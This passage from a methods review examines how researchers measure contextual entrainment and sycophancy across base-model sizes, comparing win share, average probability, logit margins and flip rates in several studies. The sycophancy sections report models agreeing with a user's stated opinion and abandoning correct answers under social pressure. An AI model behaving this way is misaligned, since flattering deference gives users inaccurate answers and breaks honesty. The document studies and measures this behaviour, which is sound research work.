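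Sharpening alone doesn't push an answer off the list of returned tokens, since it never changes the ranking. If the researcher fills in the probability of the last token returned for a missing answer, the recorded margin is the gap between the leading answer and that token. A scale factor multiplies this gap like any other, so it still cancels. But a gain in knowledge can move wrong answers down the ranking and off the list, which makes the control spread too small in the larger model. Using the median absolute margin avoids most of this error, as long as fewer than half the control margins are incomplete and the lower limits of the incomplete ones are above the median.

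### A test by direction

A researcher can sometimes rule out sharpening as the sole cause of a trend without choosing any controls. Sharpening multiplies every margin by the same factor $\beta > 1$, so it enlarges every nonzero margin and reverses none. If some margins grow with model size while others shrink, or if any change sign, no single scale factor can explain the results. Sharpening alone can't explain large model B's results, because the margin on the fifth item goes from −0.2 to 0.2.

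The test applies to margins and to differences between margins, but not to probabilities, which sharpening can move in either direction.

Kukreja and colleagues' main experiment offers a good case. They studied contextual entrainment, which *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) had identified as a model's tendency to give a token a higher logit merely because it appeared earlier in the prompt. They used factual questions covering 47 kinds of relation, such as countries and their capitals, and placed one of four kinds of text before each. In every case the text contained a distractor, a wrong answer that might tempt the model. They measured entrainment as the change in a token's logit:

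$$\Delta_t = \text{logit}(t \mid \text{context}) - \text{logit}(t \mid \text{no context})$$

For each kind of text, they fitted a power law $E = aN^b$, where $E$ is the distractor's entrainment and $N$ is the number of parameters. A negative exponent $b$ means that larger models are less affected. They tested seven Cerebras-GPT models and six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

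| Text before "The capital of Germany is" | Exponent, Cerebras-GPT | Exponent, Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| False claim: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −0.330 | −0.258 |
| Related fact: "The capital of France is Paris." | −0.135 | −0.089 |
| Irrelevant fact: "Dolphins are mammals." | +0.091 | +0.078 |
| Random word: "Telescope." | +0.217 | +0.156 |

In Cerebras-GPT, a false claim raised the distractor's logit by 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest. A random word raised it by 0.82 in the smallest and 1.97 in the largest. Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at resisting false claims but worse at ignoring irrelevant tokens.

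These exponents alone don't quite settle the test, because part of the rise in a token's logit may be shared by every logit, and a shared rise changes no probabilities. The change in the right answer's lead over the distractor, $\Delta_{\text{right}} - \Delta_{\text{distractor}}$, is a safer measure than a single logit. It is a margin with a baseline subtracted, and sharpening would enlarge it by the same factor for all four kinds of text.

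| Text added | Change in lead, Cerebras-GPT, 111M → 13B | Change in lead, Pythia, 410M → 12B |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | −6.50 → −1.07 | −2.16 → −0.77 |
| Related fact | −5.71 → −0.55 | −2.41 → −0.74 |
| Irrelevant fact | −2.97 → −4.44 | −1.89 → −2.22 |
| Random word | −0.73 → −2.18 | −1.44 → −2.13 |

In both families, the damage shrinks in the first two rows and grows in the last two, so the trends meet the test. The 95% intervals for all eight fitted exponents of these changes exclude zero, although the interval for irrelevant facts in Pythia only just does (0.009 to 0.127). The published Pythia leads don't exactly equal the differences between the published average logits, but leads recalculated from those averages change in the same directions.

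Cerebras-GPT also shows reversals. After a related fact, the right answer's lead over the distractor goes from −4.09 in the smallest model to 4.37 in the largest. After a false claim, it goes from −5.53 to 1.03. Pythia shows no such reversals. With or without added text, its average lead is positive and larger in the 12-billion-parameter model than in the smallest, so the direction of the leads alone would not have ruled out sharpening. However, their growth is very uneven, ranging from about 1.2 times for questions without added text to more than 5 times after a related fact.

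Sharpening could still explain part of why irrelevant text does more damage in larger models. The right answer's lead without added text also grows with model size, and dividing the damage by this lead gives the share of the lead that the text removes. For irrelevant facts, this share falls slightly, from 47% to 43% in Cerebras-GPT and from 21% to 20% in Pythia. For random words, it rises from 12% to 21% in Cerebras-GPT, but only from 17% to 19% in Pythia. Another way to adjust for sharpening would be to compare the models on questions where the right answer starts with the same lead.

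The divisor here comes from factual questions, so it grows with knowledge and may correct too much. But the finding that larger models are worse at ignoring irrelevant text now looks less general than it did from the exponents. It remains clear only for random words in Cerebras-GPT, and even there the largest model ends up favouring the right answer by 8.24, compared with 5.54 for the smallest. The improved resistance to false claims and related facts is more secure, since no positive scale factor could shrink those changes while enlarging the others.

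## Agreement with the user's view in pretrained models of different sizes

When a user mentions a political opinion before asking a political question, a language model often gives the answer that matches the opinion. Researchers call this sycophancy, and many attribute it to the training that turns a base model into an assistant. But two early studies also found it in base models, where it increased with model size. A later test on other base models found neither the sycophancy nor the increase. The two sides had used different scores, average probability and win share, and they argued about whether this explained their conflicting results.

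### Two early findings

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, tested Anthropic's models of up to 52 billion parameters on questions about politics, philosophy and research on language processing. Each question began with an invented user's biography, which revealed the user's view. In one example, a researcher called Alice says she disagrees with the claim that most recent work on open-ended text generation is on the wrong track, then asks whether the model agrees with it.

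Perez and colleagues measured the win share of the answer that matched the user's view. Larger models gave that answer more often, even without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a later stage of training that rewards responses people prefer. The researchers thought this was perhaps to be expected, because internet text contains conversations between people with similar views.

*Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used 1,000 questions from each of the same three areas and found the same trend in Google's PaLM base models. Agreement, measured as the percentage of a model's answers that matched the user's view, rose by 19.8% from the model with 8 billion parameters to the one with 62 billion, and by a further 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion.

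If each of those answers was the model's most probable option, the PaLM score is a top-choice rate, which sharpening can't change. If the answers were random samples, the score estimates average probability, and sharpening could have raised it. But to add 19.8 percentage points by itself, sharpening would have to multiply the smaller model's margins by more than 2.5, even if every question started at the margin where sharpening has the largest effect.

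Sharpening therefore explains neither trend well, but the tendency to agree may not have grown stronger either. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at identifying which answer matches the user's opinion. A small model that often misreads the biography would score near 50% even if it strongly favoured answers it recognised as the user's.

A weaker letter bias could also raise the win share. Suppose the user's view adds 0.4 to the margin of the matching answer in every model, and that answer is labelled A on half the questions and B on the rest.

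| Extra margin for the letter A | Win share | Average probability | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 57.8% | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 59.7% | 0.4 |

With the stronger letter bias, the model picks A every time and agrees with the user on exactly half the questions. With the weaker bias, it agrees on all of them, although the user's view has the same effect in both cases. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that letter bias weakens as base models get larger, so weaker bias could have contributed to the rise in win share that Perez and colleagues reported. Such a contribution would have been visible in the mean margin.

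When Wei and colleagues removed the biographies, the models showed no strong preference for the answers that would have matched the missing opinions. So the agreement came from the biographies, not from answers the models already favoured. The published check compares instruction-tuned versions of PaLM before and after a further training step, so it is less direct evidence about the base models.

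### A rerun on OpenAI's models

In 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist ran the questions about language-processing research on OpenAI's base models and found agreement near 50% at every size. Agreement was 53.7% for davinci, a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters, and 53.5% for the newer davinci-002, with intervals of about 51% to 56%. Another researcher reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4 on 1,000 questions.

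The questions could detect sycophancy in OpenAI's models. In an earlier, quicker test with a few hundred examples, nostalgebraist found 95% agreement with the user's view in text-davinci-002 and 93% in text-davinci-003, both of which had further training, compared with 49% in davinci.

These scores were average probabilities, which nostalgebraist had chosen because they were closer to how often a model would agree with the user when sampled. A co-author of the original paper replied that they had used the win share, and suggested that this could explain the difference. A model trained to predict text learns to spread its probability over the things people write, so it might give the matching answer only slightly more probability than the other answer, but do so on nearly every question.

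The suggestion was reasonable. If the matching answer led by 0.15 in log-probability on every question, the average probability would be 53.7%, the same as davinci's score, but the win share would be 100%. However, nostalgebraist recalculated the results using the win share and got similar results.

This rules out a mix-up between two scores. It also rules out the possibility that OpenAI's base models had the same leans as Anthropic's but a smaller scale factor, which would have kept their probabilities close to 50%. If that were so, their win share would have been as high as Anthropic's, because the win share doesn't depend on the scale factor.

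A bias toward one answer letter can hide a model's lean, as in the first row of the table above, and neither score rules this out. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found such a bias in GPT-3 models. Averaging the margins over both answer orders would show whether there is a hidden lean.

Participants in the discussion also raised two differences in procedure. Anthropic's prompts ended with words saying, in effect, that the assistant believed the best answer was the one that followed, while nostalgebraist's ended with an open bracket. Adding Anthropic's ending raised davinci's agreement from 53.7% to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002's from 53.5% to 52.6%, so the ending explains little of the gap. Participants also questioned whether Anthropic's models without RLHF were really base models, because the company had sometimes first trained its models to behave as if they had read a set of example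 conversations with a polite assistant. One of the authors said they had not used this step.

The remaining possible explanations are the training data, other differences between the model families, and untested effects of the prompt. People agree with one another more often on some websites than on others, so a base model's agreement with the user could depend on what kind of page the prompt resembles and how many such pages were in its training data. If so, Anthropic's and OpenAI's results could both be correct.

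The early findings still influence how researchers describe the subject. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites both for the statement that sycophancy tends to rise with model scale. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, says instead that trends depend on the setting and that model family and test design may be confounds. The OpenAI results better support this more cautious statement.

### Gap, push and flip

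In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measure how firmly a model holds an answer separately from how far a claim moves it. They tested 13 versions of open models from five lines of development. Each line starts from a base model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and some share a base model. The multiple-choice questions came from four datasets: 1,140 from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and the rest from ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA and a set used in earlier work on sycophancy.

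The researchers ran each question without any added claim, then with one sentence in front of it, such as "I think the answer is B." They used 40 kinds of sentence that named an option, varying the speaker, the speaker's reliability and the strength of the wording. For each prompt, they recorded the renormalised probabilities of the answer letters.

Let $\hat a$ be the model's own answer to the plain question, $x$ the answer that the sentence names, $p_0$ the probabilities without the sentence and $p_s$ the probabilities with it. Then

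$$\text{gap}_0 = \log \frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)}, \qquad \text{gap}_s = \log \frac{p_s(\hat a)}{p_s(x)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}_s$$

The model's firmness is the gap before the sentence is added. The push is how much the sentence reduces that gap, and a flip occurs if $x$ becomes the model's top answer.

For example, suppose a model gives the correct answer, C, a probability of 60% and B 20%, so C leads by 1.10 in log probability. After the user suggests B, the model gives C 35% and B 50%, and C's lead becomes −0.36. The suggestion reduces the lead by 1.46, which is more than the original 1.10, so the model's answer changes to B. If C had started with a lead of 3, the same reduction would have left it well ahead.

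To measure sycophancy, Yao and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly without help and added sentences that named a wrong option. They put the correct answer at each letter equally often. A model's bias towards the letter A still affects the gap on any one question, but an additive bias cancels out of the push because the options have the same letters with and without the added sentence.

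The researchers also had the models write their answers. The written letter matched the letter with the highest logit in at least 98.5% of cases for nearly every model and dataset. The main exception was the Mistral base model, which did not write a letter on up to a tenth of prompts.

In every base model, a claim in the prompt raised the probability of the answer it named, but much of this effect came from naming the answer, not from claiming it was correct. A sentence that only mentioned an option, such as "One of the listed options is B," had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that B was correct. In the base models, a professor's statement or the user's own opinion added only about one logit to the effect of a mention.

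This may help explain why these models deferred to claims while OpenAI's base models barely agreed with users. The biographies in Perez and colleagues' questions give an opinion without naming an answer letter, so a model's answer can't be influenced by having just seen the letter. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two experiments also differ in that one concerns facts and the other opinions.

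### Comparing models that are equally firm

A flip rate depends on both the push and the gap. Yao and colleagues therefore ranked each model's correctly answered questions by gap, divided them into fifths, and calculated the average push and the flip rate in each fifth. This let them compare how a sentence affected different models on questions with similar gaps.

From the least firm fifth to the most firm, the push varied by no more than a factor of two or three while the gap grew several-fold, so flips became far less common. The overall flip rate can be misleading when comparing base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training multiplied the median lead of a model's top answer by about 2 to 20, although accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four datasets. The post-trained models therefore flipped less often when they read "I think the answer is B," even though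 the sentence pushed them no less than it pushed the base models.

Sharpening alone does not explain this pattern. If it did, a model's lead (the logit gap between its preferred option and the other) and the shift caused by the user's claim would grow by the same factor, and the claim would flip the model's answer just as often. The following example uses two-option questions to compare a small model with two larger ones, both with leads twice as large. One is a sharper copy of the small model, so the claim also shifts its logits twice as much. In the other, the claim shifts the logits by the same amount as in the small model.

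| | Small model | Sharper copy | Firmer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads on five questions | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Push on every question | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Flip rate | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Does an answer with a lead of 4 flip? | No | Yes | No |
| Push divided by mean lead | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.42 |

The flip rate correctly stays the same in the sharper copy, but it falls by half in the firmer model, which makes the claim look less influential there. Comparing answers with the same lead corrects that mistake but wrongly makes the sharper copy seem easier to sway than the small model. A lead of 4 in the copy corresponds to a lead of only 2 in the small model, where the answer would flip too.

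Comparing two models on questions where they have equal logit gaps between answers is fair only if a logit means the same thing in both. If their scale factors might differ, it is safer to compare the models on the fifth of questions where each is least firm, then on the next fifth, and so on. Multiplying all of a model's logits by the same factor doesn't change how its questions rank, so these groups stay the same. It does change the size of the shift toward the user's view, so that shift still needs to be divided by the model's typical margin on control items.

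### Base models from 7 to 72 billion parameters

Yao and colleagues checked whether their results held in larger models by running Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 14, 32 and 72 billion on the MMLU questions. They concluded that larger base models are only slightly firmer than smaller ones. The base models' leads stayed between 2 and 5 logits from 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the plain prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model had a lead of 3.5 logits, compared with 5.0 for the post-trained 8-billion-parameter model.

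Leads of 2 to 5 logits cover a wide range of probabilities. In a choice between two options, a lead of 2 gives the favoured one 88% and a lead of 5 gives it 99.3%. The largest models' leads could be up to 2.5 times the smallest models' and still fall within this range, so the result excludes very strong sharpening but not a moderate amount. But larger models know the answers to more of these questions, which should widen their leads even at a constant scale factor. This makes the lack of any clear growth more surprising, and it is evidence against the idea that bigger base models are much sharper.

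A plain statement of the user's view moved the Llama models' answers by 2 to 4 logits at both 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the Qwen base models' answers by 1.4 to 2.8 logits at every size. Measured in logits, the larger base models' answers were about as firm as the smaller ones' and shifted about as much.

What did change was whom the models followed. Yao and colleagues subtracted the push of a professor's claim from the push of the user's claim:

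| Base models | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) | +0.75 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 to 72 billion) | +0.5 | −0.5 |

A scale factor cannot produce the change of sign in Qwen. In Llama, a scale factor that shrank the difference from 0.75 to 0.13 would also have reduced every push to about a sixth, but the push of the user's statement stayed between 2 and 4 logits. So both families shifted towards the professor as they grew. The differences are small and come from one dataset, but they suggest that, on factual questions, a larger base model gives less weight to the user relative to an expert, which is the opposite of what the early findings alone might lead a reader to expect.

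### Fifty-six models under pressure

Yao and colleagues' main experiments used models of nearly the same size. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) designed their study, *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, to separate the effects of size and instruction tuning. They tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters from six families: OLMo 2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2.

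Each prompt offered the correct answer to a factual question and one plausible wrong answer. The researchers kept a question only if the model favoured the correct answer without any pressure and had given it at least once in 20 attempts to answer freely. They then applied 13 kinds of social pressure, which produced about 147,000 observations. In eight kinds, someone endorsed the wrong answer: the user (at four levels of certainty), an expert, a random person, a majority, or someone offering a bribe. The other five mentioned a social fact, such as that the user was a professor, without endorsing any answer.

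The measurements are close to those of Yao and colleagues. De Marez and colleagues average the correct answer's margin over both answer orders and call its value without pressure, $S_0$, the truth margin. Pressure changes it to $S_t$, and the shift is $\Delta S = S_t - S_0$, which is the push with the sign reversed. The difference between a small and a large model under pressure then splits into two parts:

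$$S_t^{\text{large}} - S_t^{\text{small}} = \left(S_0^{\text{large}} - S_0^{\text{small}}\right) + \left(\Delta S^{\text{large}} - \Delta S^{\text{small}}\right)$$

Suppose pressure lowers a small model's truth margin from 1.0 to −0.5 and a large model's from 3.0 to 1.0. The large model's margin falls by 0.5 more, but the large model still favors the right answer because its margin started 2.0 higher. It ends up 1.5 ahead of the small model.

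Across all the models, an endorsement of the wrong answer flipped between 17% and 55% of answers, depending on who gave it and how firmly. The control sentences, which contained no endorsement, flipped fewer than 1%. De Marez and colleagues conclude that the endorsement, rather than the social setting alone, changes the answers. But none of the control sentences named the wrong answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of endorsing an answer from the effect of mentioning it. Mentioning the answer accounted for a large part of the effect in Yao and colleagues' results.

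To study the effect of size, they compared the smallest and largest model in each family on questions that both answered correctly without pressure. They did this separately for base and instruction-tuned models. The table gives median changes in logits. A positive number in the second row means that the larger model responded less to pressure.

| From smallest to largest | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
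|---|---|---|
| Truth margin | +2.88 | +7.68 |
| Response to pressure | −0.85 | +1.44 |
| Margin under pressure | +2.19 | +9.55 |

The first two rows don't add up exactly to the third because they are medians. In base models, both the truth margin and the response to pressure grew with size, but the truth margin grew more.

Sharpening enlarges truth margins and shifts together, so it could account for some of this. Sharpening alone would produce the same two medians if the small models' typical shift were about 30% of their typical truth margin. De Marez and colleagues address this problem when they compare base models with instruction-tuned ones, by dividing every shift by the standard deviation of that model's truth margins. The instruction-tuned models' truth margins had 3.9 times the spread. Their response to pressure was stronger by 2.67 in raw logits, but after the division there was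 no detectable difference. The comparison between sizes uses raw logits, so the −0.85 doesn't establish that larger base models are easier to influence once their sharpness is taken into account.

The individual answers are better evidence. In the base models, 716 answers flipped under pressure only in the smaller model, and 129 flipped only in the larger one. Sharpening alone would have left both counts at zero, because it never changes the sign of a margin. The larger base models were therefore more resistant to pressure on the same questions, most likely because they had learned the answers better.

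This improvement does not show up in the overall flip rate. When De Marez and colleagues divided each base model's questions into quarters by truth margin, the flip rate in each quarter had no significant correlation with size. One possible reason is that a larger model answers more questions correctly, so its quarters include harder questions that were excluded for the smaller model. The test may also have been too weak to detect a trend. The study matched 23 base models with instruction-tuned versions, and with about that many models a correlation has to reach roughly 0.41 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlations were all below 0.35, which is compatible with a modest trend.

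Flip rates also conflict on whether base models are more or less sycophantic than assistants. De Marez and colleagues found that 23.3% of answers flipped in base models and 16.3% in instruction-tuned models on identical questions. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports the reverse, with base models flipping much less. Its cues include a false record of an earlier reply by the assistant, which resembles a conversation more than a claim placed before a question does. Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly keep a correct answer when the user merely objects to it in conversation, but every post-trained version abandons it more often than its base model.

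### How the two size results fit together

The studies seem to disagree about whether larger base models are firmer.

| | Yao and colleagues | De Marez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base models compared by size | 7 to 72 billion parameters, two families | 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, six families |
| Questions | MMLU, up to four options | Correct answer against one plausible wrong answer |
| Lead before any pressure | 2 to 5 logits at every size | Rises by 2.88 logits |
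| Effect of a claim | No decrease with size | Increases by 0.85 logits |

The two findings would agree if most of the growth in firmness happened below about 7 billion parameters. That is plausible, since the smallest models in De Marez and colleagues' study have the most room to improve on everyday facts. But comparing only the smallest and largest model in a family can't show where the growth occurred. The difference could also come from the choice of questions. De Marez and colleagues looked only at questions that both models already answered correctly, and a model can become more certain of those answers while remaining uncertain about much of MMLU.

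Both studies find that a claim shifts a larger base model's logits at least as far as a smaller one's. This conflicts with the results of Kukreja and colleagues, who found that a false statement about a capital city did much less damage in larger Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models than in smaller ones. Their prompts had no lettered options and no speaker, and the false statement used the same wording as the sentence to be completed, so a small model could easily copy the wrong city from it. Copying a sentence and deferring to a person may change with size in different ways, so neither result should be treated as a measure of resistance to false claims in general.

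### Which measure supports which claim about size

| Claim about larger base models | Suitable measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| They side with the user on more opinion questions | Win share, after averaging margins over answer orders | Win share without this averaging rose in Anthropic's models and stayed near 50% in OpenAI's |
| Their sampled answers match the user's opinion more often | Average probability | Near 50% at every size in OpenAI's models |
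| They hold correct answers more firmly | Lead before any claim, divided by the spread on control items | Raw leads grew between 0.3 and 32 billion parameters, with no clear growth from 7 to 72 billion |
| A user's claim influences them more | Push beyond that of a bare mention, divided by the same spread | Raw push did not shrink with size |
| They keep more correct answers under pressure | Flips on the same questions, counted in each direction | 716 answers held only in the larger model, 129 only in the smaller |
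| They follow experts over users | Sign of the difference between the two pushes | The sign changed towards the expert in Qwen2.5 |

The PaLM results support the first claim if the answers were each model's most probable option, and the second if they were samples. Neither claim is about how much influence the user has. The evidence about influence comes almost entirely from factual questions, where a model's own answer can be much more probable than the alternatives. On an opinion question where no answer is much more probable than the others, even a small influence from the user decides the answer.

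A researcher could measure the push on opinions by running every question twice, with the same user holding opposite views. Let $m_{\text{agree}}$ be the margin of "agree" over "disagree" when the user agrees with the claim, and $m_{\text{disagree}}$ the same margin when the user disagrees. Then

$$\text{push} = \frac{m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{disagree}}}{2}$$

If the two margins are 1.3 and −0.3, the user's view moves the margin by 0.8 in either direction. The average of the two margins, 0.5, is the model's own lean towards agreeing, including any letter bias. Subtracting one margin from the other removes that lean, but the researcher still has to divide the result by the spread on control items before comparing model sizes. Perez and colleagues' questions would suit this test, which needs only the logits of open base models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.
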